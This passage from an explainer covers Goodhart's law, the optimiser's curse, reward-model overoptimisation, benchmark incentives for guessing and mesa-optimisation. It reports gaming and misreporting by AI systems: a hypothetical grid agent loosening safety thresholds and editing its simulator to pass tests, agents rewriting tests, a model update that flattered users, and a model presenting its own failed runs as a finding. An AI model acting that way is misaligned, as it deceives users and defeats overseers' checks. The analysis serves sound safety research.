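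*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, to 2.5 standard deviations for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000. It shrinks when some options really are better than others. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

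The clinic's choice did no harm, since all ten treatments were equally good. It only expected too much. But the curse can also lead to a wrong choice when some estimates are noisier than others, because a noisy estimate is more likely to come out on top by luck. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the planner would have expected without it. If true values vary around a mean m with variance v, and an estimate x has error variance e, the adjusted estimate is

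m + (x − m) × v/(v + e)

If m = 0 and v = 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 drops to 0.6. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 drops only to 1.6, so the second option is the better choice.

Among all options with the same adjusted estimate, the average true value equals that estimate, which is the same property that calibration gives probabilities. A planner who picks the option with the highest adjusted estimate will not be disappointed on average, as long as m, v and e are right.

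### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

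- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to damage.
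- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer makes it longer but no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out.
- Adversarial: other people with different goals exploit the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

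Several forms of Goodhart's law often occur together. The optimiser's curse is an example of the regressional form, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes a day look more like the extremal form, since salt does little harm in the amounts people normally eat.

The harm from the regressional form of Goodhart's law depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the true score plus an independent error, then select a smaller and smaller share of options with the highest proxy scores. If both the true scores and the errors follow bell curves, stricter selection keeps raising the average true score of the selected options. If the true scores have an upper limit and large errors are somewhat more common than a bell curve allows,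 the average levels off. If large errors are even more common, the average rises and then falls.

In a made-up example of the fall, true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy equals the true score, except that one option in 1,000, picked at random, gets an extra point. The correlation between proxy and true score is 0.994.

| Options selected by proxy | Average true score |
|---|---|
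| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 |
| Top 3% | 0.97 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.50 |

The strictest selection favours only error, so the options it picks are no better on average than options chosen at random. They are also no worse when errors are independent of the true score, because a good option is always at least as likely as a bad one to score above any given threshold.

For stricter selection by a proxy to lower the true score, the proxy has to overrate bad options in particular. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have the same mean and variance at every true score, but the most extreme errors occur where the true score is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the average true score of the selected options falls without limit.

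### A proxy that leaves something out

A common reason for overrating bad options is that the proxy omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, the state of the world is a list of attributes. A person's utility, which measures how good the state is for her, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

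In one example, a machine recommends content to users of an online platform. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of these four quantities, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

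Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. The machine raises the first two equally, at the equal expense of the other two:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
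| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a tiny cut in diversity allows revenue to rise by seven times as much. By the fifth row, gaining one unit of revenue requires cutting diversity by seven units. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers utility by 12%.

Everything after the third row is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the range in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. Before that point, the same machine with the same incomplete proxy greatly benefited its designer.

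Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. This holds for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. The result is not always disastrous, since with minimums of zero the designer in the example ends up 12% worse off than when she started.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. The first is that, for any level of utility, states of the world far enough away in any direction are either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. Optimising the proxy will then eventually bring the designer's utility down to any given level, however low. They also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, a machine could maximise some incomplete proxy while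 utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

The first condition holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses. Suppose x and y can add up to at most 2, utility is 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, and the proxy is x. Moving from x = 0 and y = 2 to x = y = 1 raises utility from 0.75 to 1. But utility falls to about −2 at x = 4 and y = −2, and to about −1,022 at x = 12 and y = −10. Each further unit moved from y to x roughly doubles the damage, until y reaches its floor. If utility were x + y, these transfers would not change it. The recommendation example can't produce an unlimited loss even with lower floors, because pushing an attribute below zero makes its square larger and frees no resources.

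The designer can avoid this loss of utility by changing the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses. In their model, the proxy can include only a few attributes at a time, and the designer switches to the most sensitive ones at regular intervals. They prove that small increases in such a proxy also increase utility, provided the machine never wastes resources. In the example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes until all four reach 5. A designer who checks often enough would stop the machine there, at the maximum utility of 20.

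This requires the decision-maker to know the current level of every attribute and how much she values it, including the ones she couldn't put into the proxy. The machine must also work slowly enough for her to react, and must not prevent her from changing its objective. If it might also waste resources, the only safe choice in this model is to switch it off immediately. Another solution is to hold the missing attributes constant, but she needs to know what they are.

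The model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report an objection by Neth that a proxy might depend on every attribute and still be too simple. They therefore study proxies that are nearly correct. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches, whose positions can be combined in four ways. Its objective matches human values for three of the combinations but gives the highest score to the fourth, so a strong enough optimiser chooses the fourth, which makes two trains crash.

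Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where no state is perfect and some states are better than others, a single wrong score can make the worst outcome the target. This is a worst-case result. Underrating one of the slower but safe combinations would have done no harm, and the theorem does not give the probability of either kind of mistake.

### How much information a safe objective needs

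In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use two quantities from information theory to work out how much information a designer would have to give a very capable machine to make its objective safe.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂[P(x)/Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible x. It equals the extra log loss that a forecaster suffers on average by using Q when P is correct. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Going from a random choice among eight options to always choosing the same one is a divergence of 3 bits.

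Mutual information measures how much learning one unknown tells someone about another. It is the average KL divergence between what she should believe about the second after learning the first and what she should have believed before. A witness who always reports a coin toss correctly provides 1 bit about it. One who is wrong 11% of the time provides half a bit, and one who guesses provides none.

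In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome is a whole course of events, and the designer has a true reward for each one. She gives the machine a proxy reward once, at the beginning. The machine learns how the world works and follows the policy that maximises the proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, so it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the best average reward from a policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot run by an untrained neural network, for instance, will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best average true reward from fully optimising a goal that contains no such information. They expect the second to be much worse, because a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.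 They place a threshold between the two benchmarks and call average performance below it catastrophic.

Let t be the threshold and let b be the second benchmark plus half the standard deviation of its results. Let a be the chance that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome has the highest chance. The theorem is that a machine can reach the threshold only if the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward is at least

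KL(t‖b) / a

where KL(t‖b) compares a coin that lands heads with probability t to one that lands heads with probability b.

In a simple case, every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and b is the share of outcomes that are safe. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If only one in a million is, she has to provide guidance on about a million outcomes before the machine is likely to find an attainable one. The KL divergence is the information she needs to provide for each outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

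Suppose that share is one in 1,000, one outcome in a million is attainable, and the threshold is a 50% chance of safety. The divergence is about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits about the true reward, which is only half a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive if safe or attainable outcomes are far rarer than this.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger of maximising a proxy with a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards the agent for having few outages and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Both changes improve its score and raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted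 at random would struggle to get even one change accepted, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. The designer could rule out each trick once she knew about it, but there may be too many to list in advance.

For this agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure needs more support than they give it. The bound depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of that outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough, however long the description. A terabyte would be necessary only if safe outcomes were so rare that writing out the odds took trillions of digits. That may be true among all conceivable sequences of prompts and logs, since most of them are noise, but an agent working on a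 real power grid couldn't produce most of that noise.

### Limited optimisation

The same paper proves that a poor proxy can still be useful if the machine doesn't optimise it too hard. Instead of the single best policy, the machine picks a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × average proxy reward − KL(P‖P₀)

P₀ spreads probability evenly over the best policies available without any information, and λ is the optimisation pressure. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, the solution multiplies each policy's probability under P₀ by e^(λ × proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

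Suppose there are 1,000 policies. Of these, 899 achieve nothing and have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. Another 100 are useful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.5. The last is ruinous, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

| Pressure λ | Divergence from P₀, in bits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
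| 4 | 3.8 | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 1.79 | −0.70 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Optimising the proxy moderately mostly moves probability to the useful policies, because there are a hundred of them, but optimising it harder moves nearly all the probability to the one ruinous policy.

Marklund and colleagues call their general result Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy containing no more than that information will beat the first benchmark at some level of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that some of the policies that looked equally good without information are in fact better than others.

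The law guarantees that a good level of pressure exists, but it doesn't help the designer find it. The proxy reward increases with every row of the table, so she would have to observe the true reward to know when to stop. Developers of language models limit KL divergence in much the same way, and researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in those models.

### Independent rewards and attainable outcomes

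The information bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next. Real preferences have far more structure, a limitation Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The quantity a then becomes the chance that the machine can bring about at least one outcome in a given group.

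They argue that this barely changes the bound, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The result depends heavily on that assumption. A group might contain 1,000 outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. If they all become attainable together or not at all, a is still 1 in 1,000, and the designer needs guidance on about 1,000 groups. If each is attainable independently, the machine can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and guidance on two groups is usually enough. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody has touched the safety settings" is probably closer to the second case, because there are many ways to achieve it.

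The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to which ones people like. There are reasons to doubt this. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), explains that the present state of the world carries information about human preferences because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves and evolved to want things it already contains, such as oxygen. If the outcomes a machine can attain carry some of the same information, the designer has an advantage that the bound leaves out.

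### A new definition of catastrophe

That paper, from November 2026, also replaces the two benchmarks. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the machine. The orthogonal value is what she can expect from a course of events unrelated to her preferences, which the definition takes to be the one that the shortest computer program can generate. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

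V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

η is roughly the share of the existing benefits that the machine undoes. In the paper's small grid world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that averages 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the gap between the baseline and orthogonal values.

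Another of the paper's examples is set in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. A player who has spent a long time building a city can bring in an AI helper. The orthogonal value is like that of a world filled with random blocks. Her city would be gone, which most players would call a catastrophe, but a malicious helper could do worse. If she had a phobia of spiders, it could build her a city of giant spiders. Marklund and colleagues want a benchmark for machines that are indifferent to people's wishes, so the worst possible outcome is unsuitable.

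They now call their earlier kind of definition problematic because it relied on what a very competent machine with an unrelated goal would happen to achieve, which is far from obvious. The March theorem uses the old benchmark. If such a machine did less damage than they expect, b would be higher and less information would be required.

The new definition also has a weakness, because V is an average over possible outcomes, taken before anyone knows which will occur. Suppose the orthogonal value is zero and a machine has a 90% chance of doubling the baseline value and a 10% chance of reducing it to zero. Its average value is 1.8 times the baseline, so the machine isn't harmful under the definition, let alone catastrophic, though many people would disagree.

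### Applying the theorems to present systems

The March theorem is about a machine that has an exact model of its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy, and no present system does either. Developers commonly stop training early and then deploy the model with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, though they leave open whether it might behave as if it were. The theorem also doesn't cover training a model to imitate human text, because that training scores each action rather than the outcome.

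Developers also choose whether to keep an objective fixed. They can revise a proxy after seeing what it leads to, or have the machine request feedback when it is uncertain about an outcome. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such updating but prove nothing about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that it could help a great deal, if people can see what is going wrong and the machine doesn't prevent them from intervening.

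Even for a machine that fits the assumptions, the bound shows only that a proxy with too little information about human preferences leads to catastrophic performance on average. A proxy with enough information may still be unsafe. The paper also does not estimate how many bits about human preferences a current reward model contains. Developers usually build these models on networks already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and whatever those networks learned about people's wishes counts towards the total. So nobody can yet say whether a real system's reward model contains enough information to meet the bound.

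Marklund and colleagues describe most known cases of machines exploiting flawed objectives as benign. Their argument concerns much more capable machines, so these cases neither confirm nor refute it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, warns against reading too much into Goodhart's law, because some proxies never become harmful and stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce the true objective. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so developers need to test a proxy under the optimisation pressure they plan to apply.

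## Language models trained on human ratings and test scores

After its first training, a language model predicts text. If a user types a question about a medicine, the model may reply with five more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another. Developers want helpful answers, but nobody can write a formula for helpfulness. They therefore train the model on a second objective, built from people's judgements of its answers, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

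### From ratings to an objective

The language model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

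P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. The probability rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if it leads by 2. Developers fit the reward model by minimising log loss on the raters' choices. If a rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 when A leads by 1 point and 1.31 when A trails by 1.

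The best possible reward model therefore reproduces how often raters choose each answer, but not how much the choice matters. Suppose nine raters in ten pick answer A because it reads better, and the tenth picks B because A gives the wrong dose of a drug. The fitted reward for A is higher than for B by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 points. The gap would be the same if the tenth rater had picked B only because A misspelt a name.

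The reward model then becomes the objective for the language model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard form:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the language model in training and π₀ is a copy of it from before this stage. β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. This is the limited optimisation of the previous section, with 1/β as the pressure λ, so the ideal solution reweights each answer by e^(r/β). If an answer has a probability of 1% under π₀ and scores 3 points more than every alternative, its probability rises to 17% with β = 1 and to 80% with β = 0.5.

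Developers apply this penalty because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that raters saw. Strong optimisation moves the language model towards answers that were rare in that data. Wang and colleagues explain that superficial signs of quality, such as formatting or an authoritative tone, can dominate the scores of these answers. Raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so an invented answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

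To cut costs, some developers use another language model as the rater, which passes on that model's biases, and others skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded choices.

### Measured overoptimisation

To find where optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true reward of more answers than human raters can score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

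The simplest way to optimise is best-of-N: generate N answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method they fitted the curve

gain in gold reward = d × (a − b × d), where d = √K

and K is the KL divergence from the original model. The gain first rises roughly in line with √K. It peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that d it is back to zero. Later researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model.

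Gao and his co-authors didn't find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a method whose gain grows at the same rate, up to a constant factor.

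The limit from K comes from the arithmetic behind the optimiser's curse. The best of N random draws improves very slowly as N grows, while the divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. If the reward model were perfect, the results would be:

| Answers generated, N | Divergence K | Average gain, in units of σ | Upper limit, √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
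| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The limit from the data has a similar explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared answer could only pick the best of the about 2pM relevant ones.

Ignoring constants, the gain grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the data-limited gain by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. To get the full benefit, the developer also has to let K grow by about 6.9. A smaller increase wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

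Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs, making up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxies, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve fit significantly better than the log M curve for the two larger sizes when the gold model's choices were free of noise. These results are strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Because of the constant a, the measured gains also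 need not grow by a factor of exactly 1.4.

Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so increasing M also increased the number of prompts, from two to 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model against the proxies.

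The theory explains why true reward rises and then levels off, but not why it later falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the average true reward given the data, much like Smith and Winkler's adjusted estimates. Optimising such a proxy harder can't lower the average true reward. Real reward models aren't adjusted this way, and they overrate some bad answers. Lowering the score where a reward model is uncertain, or combining several reward models, reduces the damage.

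### A model update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI wrote that month that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had begun to give overly supportive but insincere answers.

In a follow-up in early May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

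A thumbs-up shows how a user feels when she reads an answer, perhaps long before she learns whether the advice was good. The trial with users relied on much the same kind of reaction, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem. The company is explaining its own mistake, and the update included several changes, so its account doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed.

### Rewards from checkable results

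For some tasks, a program can check the result. Developers can give a reward of 1 if code passes its tests or if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and 0 otherwise, so a confident tone does not increase the reward.

However, such checks are narrow. Suppose a developer wants a program that can sort any list, but tests it on only three. A program that stores those three lists in sorted order gets the same reward as a real sorting program. Wang and colleagues note that, similarly, a model that guesses the answer to a mathematics problem and invents a derivation gets the same reward as one that works it out. An agent that can edit files may also be able to rewrite the tests.

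How much this matters depends on how many incorrect programs pass the tests. If 1% of the programs a model writes are correct, and 10% of the incorrect ones also pass, then about 11% pass in total. The ideal solution under the KL penalty raises the probability of all passing programs by the same factor, because they all have the same reward. As β falls, the pass rate approaches 100%, but the correct share approaches only about 9%. If only 0.1% of incorrect programs pass, the correct share approaches 91%.

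In this example, the true objective rises from 1% to 9% and then levels off without falling, while the score becomes nearly perfect. Real training could end up above or below 9%, depending on whether correct programs or shortcuts are easier to find.

### Why test scores reward guessing

Developers also use test scores to choose between training methods, data and finished models, so a benchmark can act as an objective even if nobody trains on it directly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence.

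Some of the falsehoods start with text prediction. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that is missing from its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate, devised by Alan Turing, of how often a new question will concern a fact that doesn't appear at all. A model fitted by log loss learns that a date usually follows a question about a birthday, so it produces a date, which is almost always wrong if that person's birthday wasn't in the training text.

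Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong, even if that text contains no errors. The exact bound subtracts some correction terms and comes to about 18% for 100 million training examples. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly, so later training has to remove the errors.

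Most benchmarks discourage models from admitting uncertainty, because they give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it doesn't, so it maximizes its expected score by always guessing. If it is asked for someone's birthday and picks a random date, it still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

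A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. This is the doctor's cost threshold again, with a wrong answer in place of the false alarm and a missed point in place of the missed illness.

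OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two columns here give the average score per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins. Any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the order.

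Examiners may disagree about the right penalty for a wrong answer, because the harm depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym is less serious than one about the load limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each question so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

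They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and gives no answer if they don't. These are the average scores per question:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Same, with check | Stated penalty of 1 | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
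| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the check based on accuracy alone but adopt it based on scores that include the stated penalty. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

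The check also slightly improved accuracy when the question told the model to make its best guess. That comparison is less informative because the researchers changed the method, asking the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer.

The experiment shows that which version of a model looks better can depend on the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new rule, so they haven't shown how much less common false answers would be if benchmarks used it. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be. A model that withholds an answer when a question states the penalty may not do so in ordinary conversation.

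### Benchmark scores and real work

A benchmark can also mislead by leaving out much of what a job involves. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the results by the standards they would use for an employee's work, and a score of 100% means the task is fit to hand over to the model.

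Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a score of 65% still means failing the task, because a manager would reject or revise the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement.

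A month later the group tested newer versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost tie at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

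In October the mismatch had gone the other way, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it on Epoch's work. With so few tasks, a few results could account for much of a 17-point gap, and Epoch's work isn't typical of every office. Still, someone choosing between the two newest models for this work would have learned almost nothing from the index.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks and work diverge. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match what a job requires. Developers also sometimes train for the benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives a related explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which he considers very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something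 else. This is a commentator's impression from using the model, and confirming it would require details of the model's training.

Scores on real work are rising too. The Remote Labor Index consists of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on each project with a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better supporting software, so improvements in the models may not account for the whole increase.

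## Whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on

Suppose the clinic's manager asks a language model for the plan that gains the most life-years, but it recommends the plan that treats the most patients, 28 A patients and 3 B patients. Its developers trained it to predict text, then to earn high ratings and test scores.

The training objective, the goal stated in the prompt and the goal that best explains the model's behaviour can therefore all differ. The developer knows the training objective, and anyone can read the prompt. Observers have to infer the goal that best explains the behaviour from what the model does, and they can mistake an arithmetic error for a different goal.

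### What training might produce

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. It searches for actions that do well by an internal objective that nobody wrote down. The training loss depends only on what the network does, so any internal objective that leads to the same actions on the training cases gets the same loss. The inner alignment problem is getting the internal objective to match the training objective. Outer alignment means getting the training objective to match what people want.

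Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative. If learned optimisers turn out to be very unlikely, the inner problem doesn't arise. They add that a bad objective may do less damage in a model that isn't an optimiser, because the model might not push the objective to an extreme.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against the common assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can't have both. An agent trained to find pizza, for example, would qualify only if it reliably gave up the pizza to get the reward.

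His argument rests on how the usual training methods use reward. In the simplest of them, the computer changes the parameters θ after each action by

step size × reward × slope of log π(action given situation) with respect to θ

where π is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The reward only sets how strongly the update favours that action, and the network need not receive it as an input. If an agent has earned reward only by finding pizza, training has strengthened whatever led it to pizza. If it has never tried tampering with the reward, training has never strengthened tampering.

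Turner limits the claim to methods of this type. Critics object that even with these methods, a network could learn an internal procedure for predicting and seeking reward, since such a procedure would score well. The equation shows only that training a network on reward doesn't automatically make it seek reward, so it doesn't rule out this possibility.

A third view is that a language model only continues text, so any goals belong to the characters in the text. Powell holds a strong version, denying that neural networks can work towards a goal. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds give a subtler version in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. When a model outputs that it has thought of an object, it need not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the result may be a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

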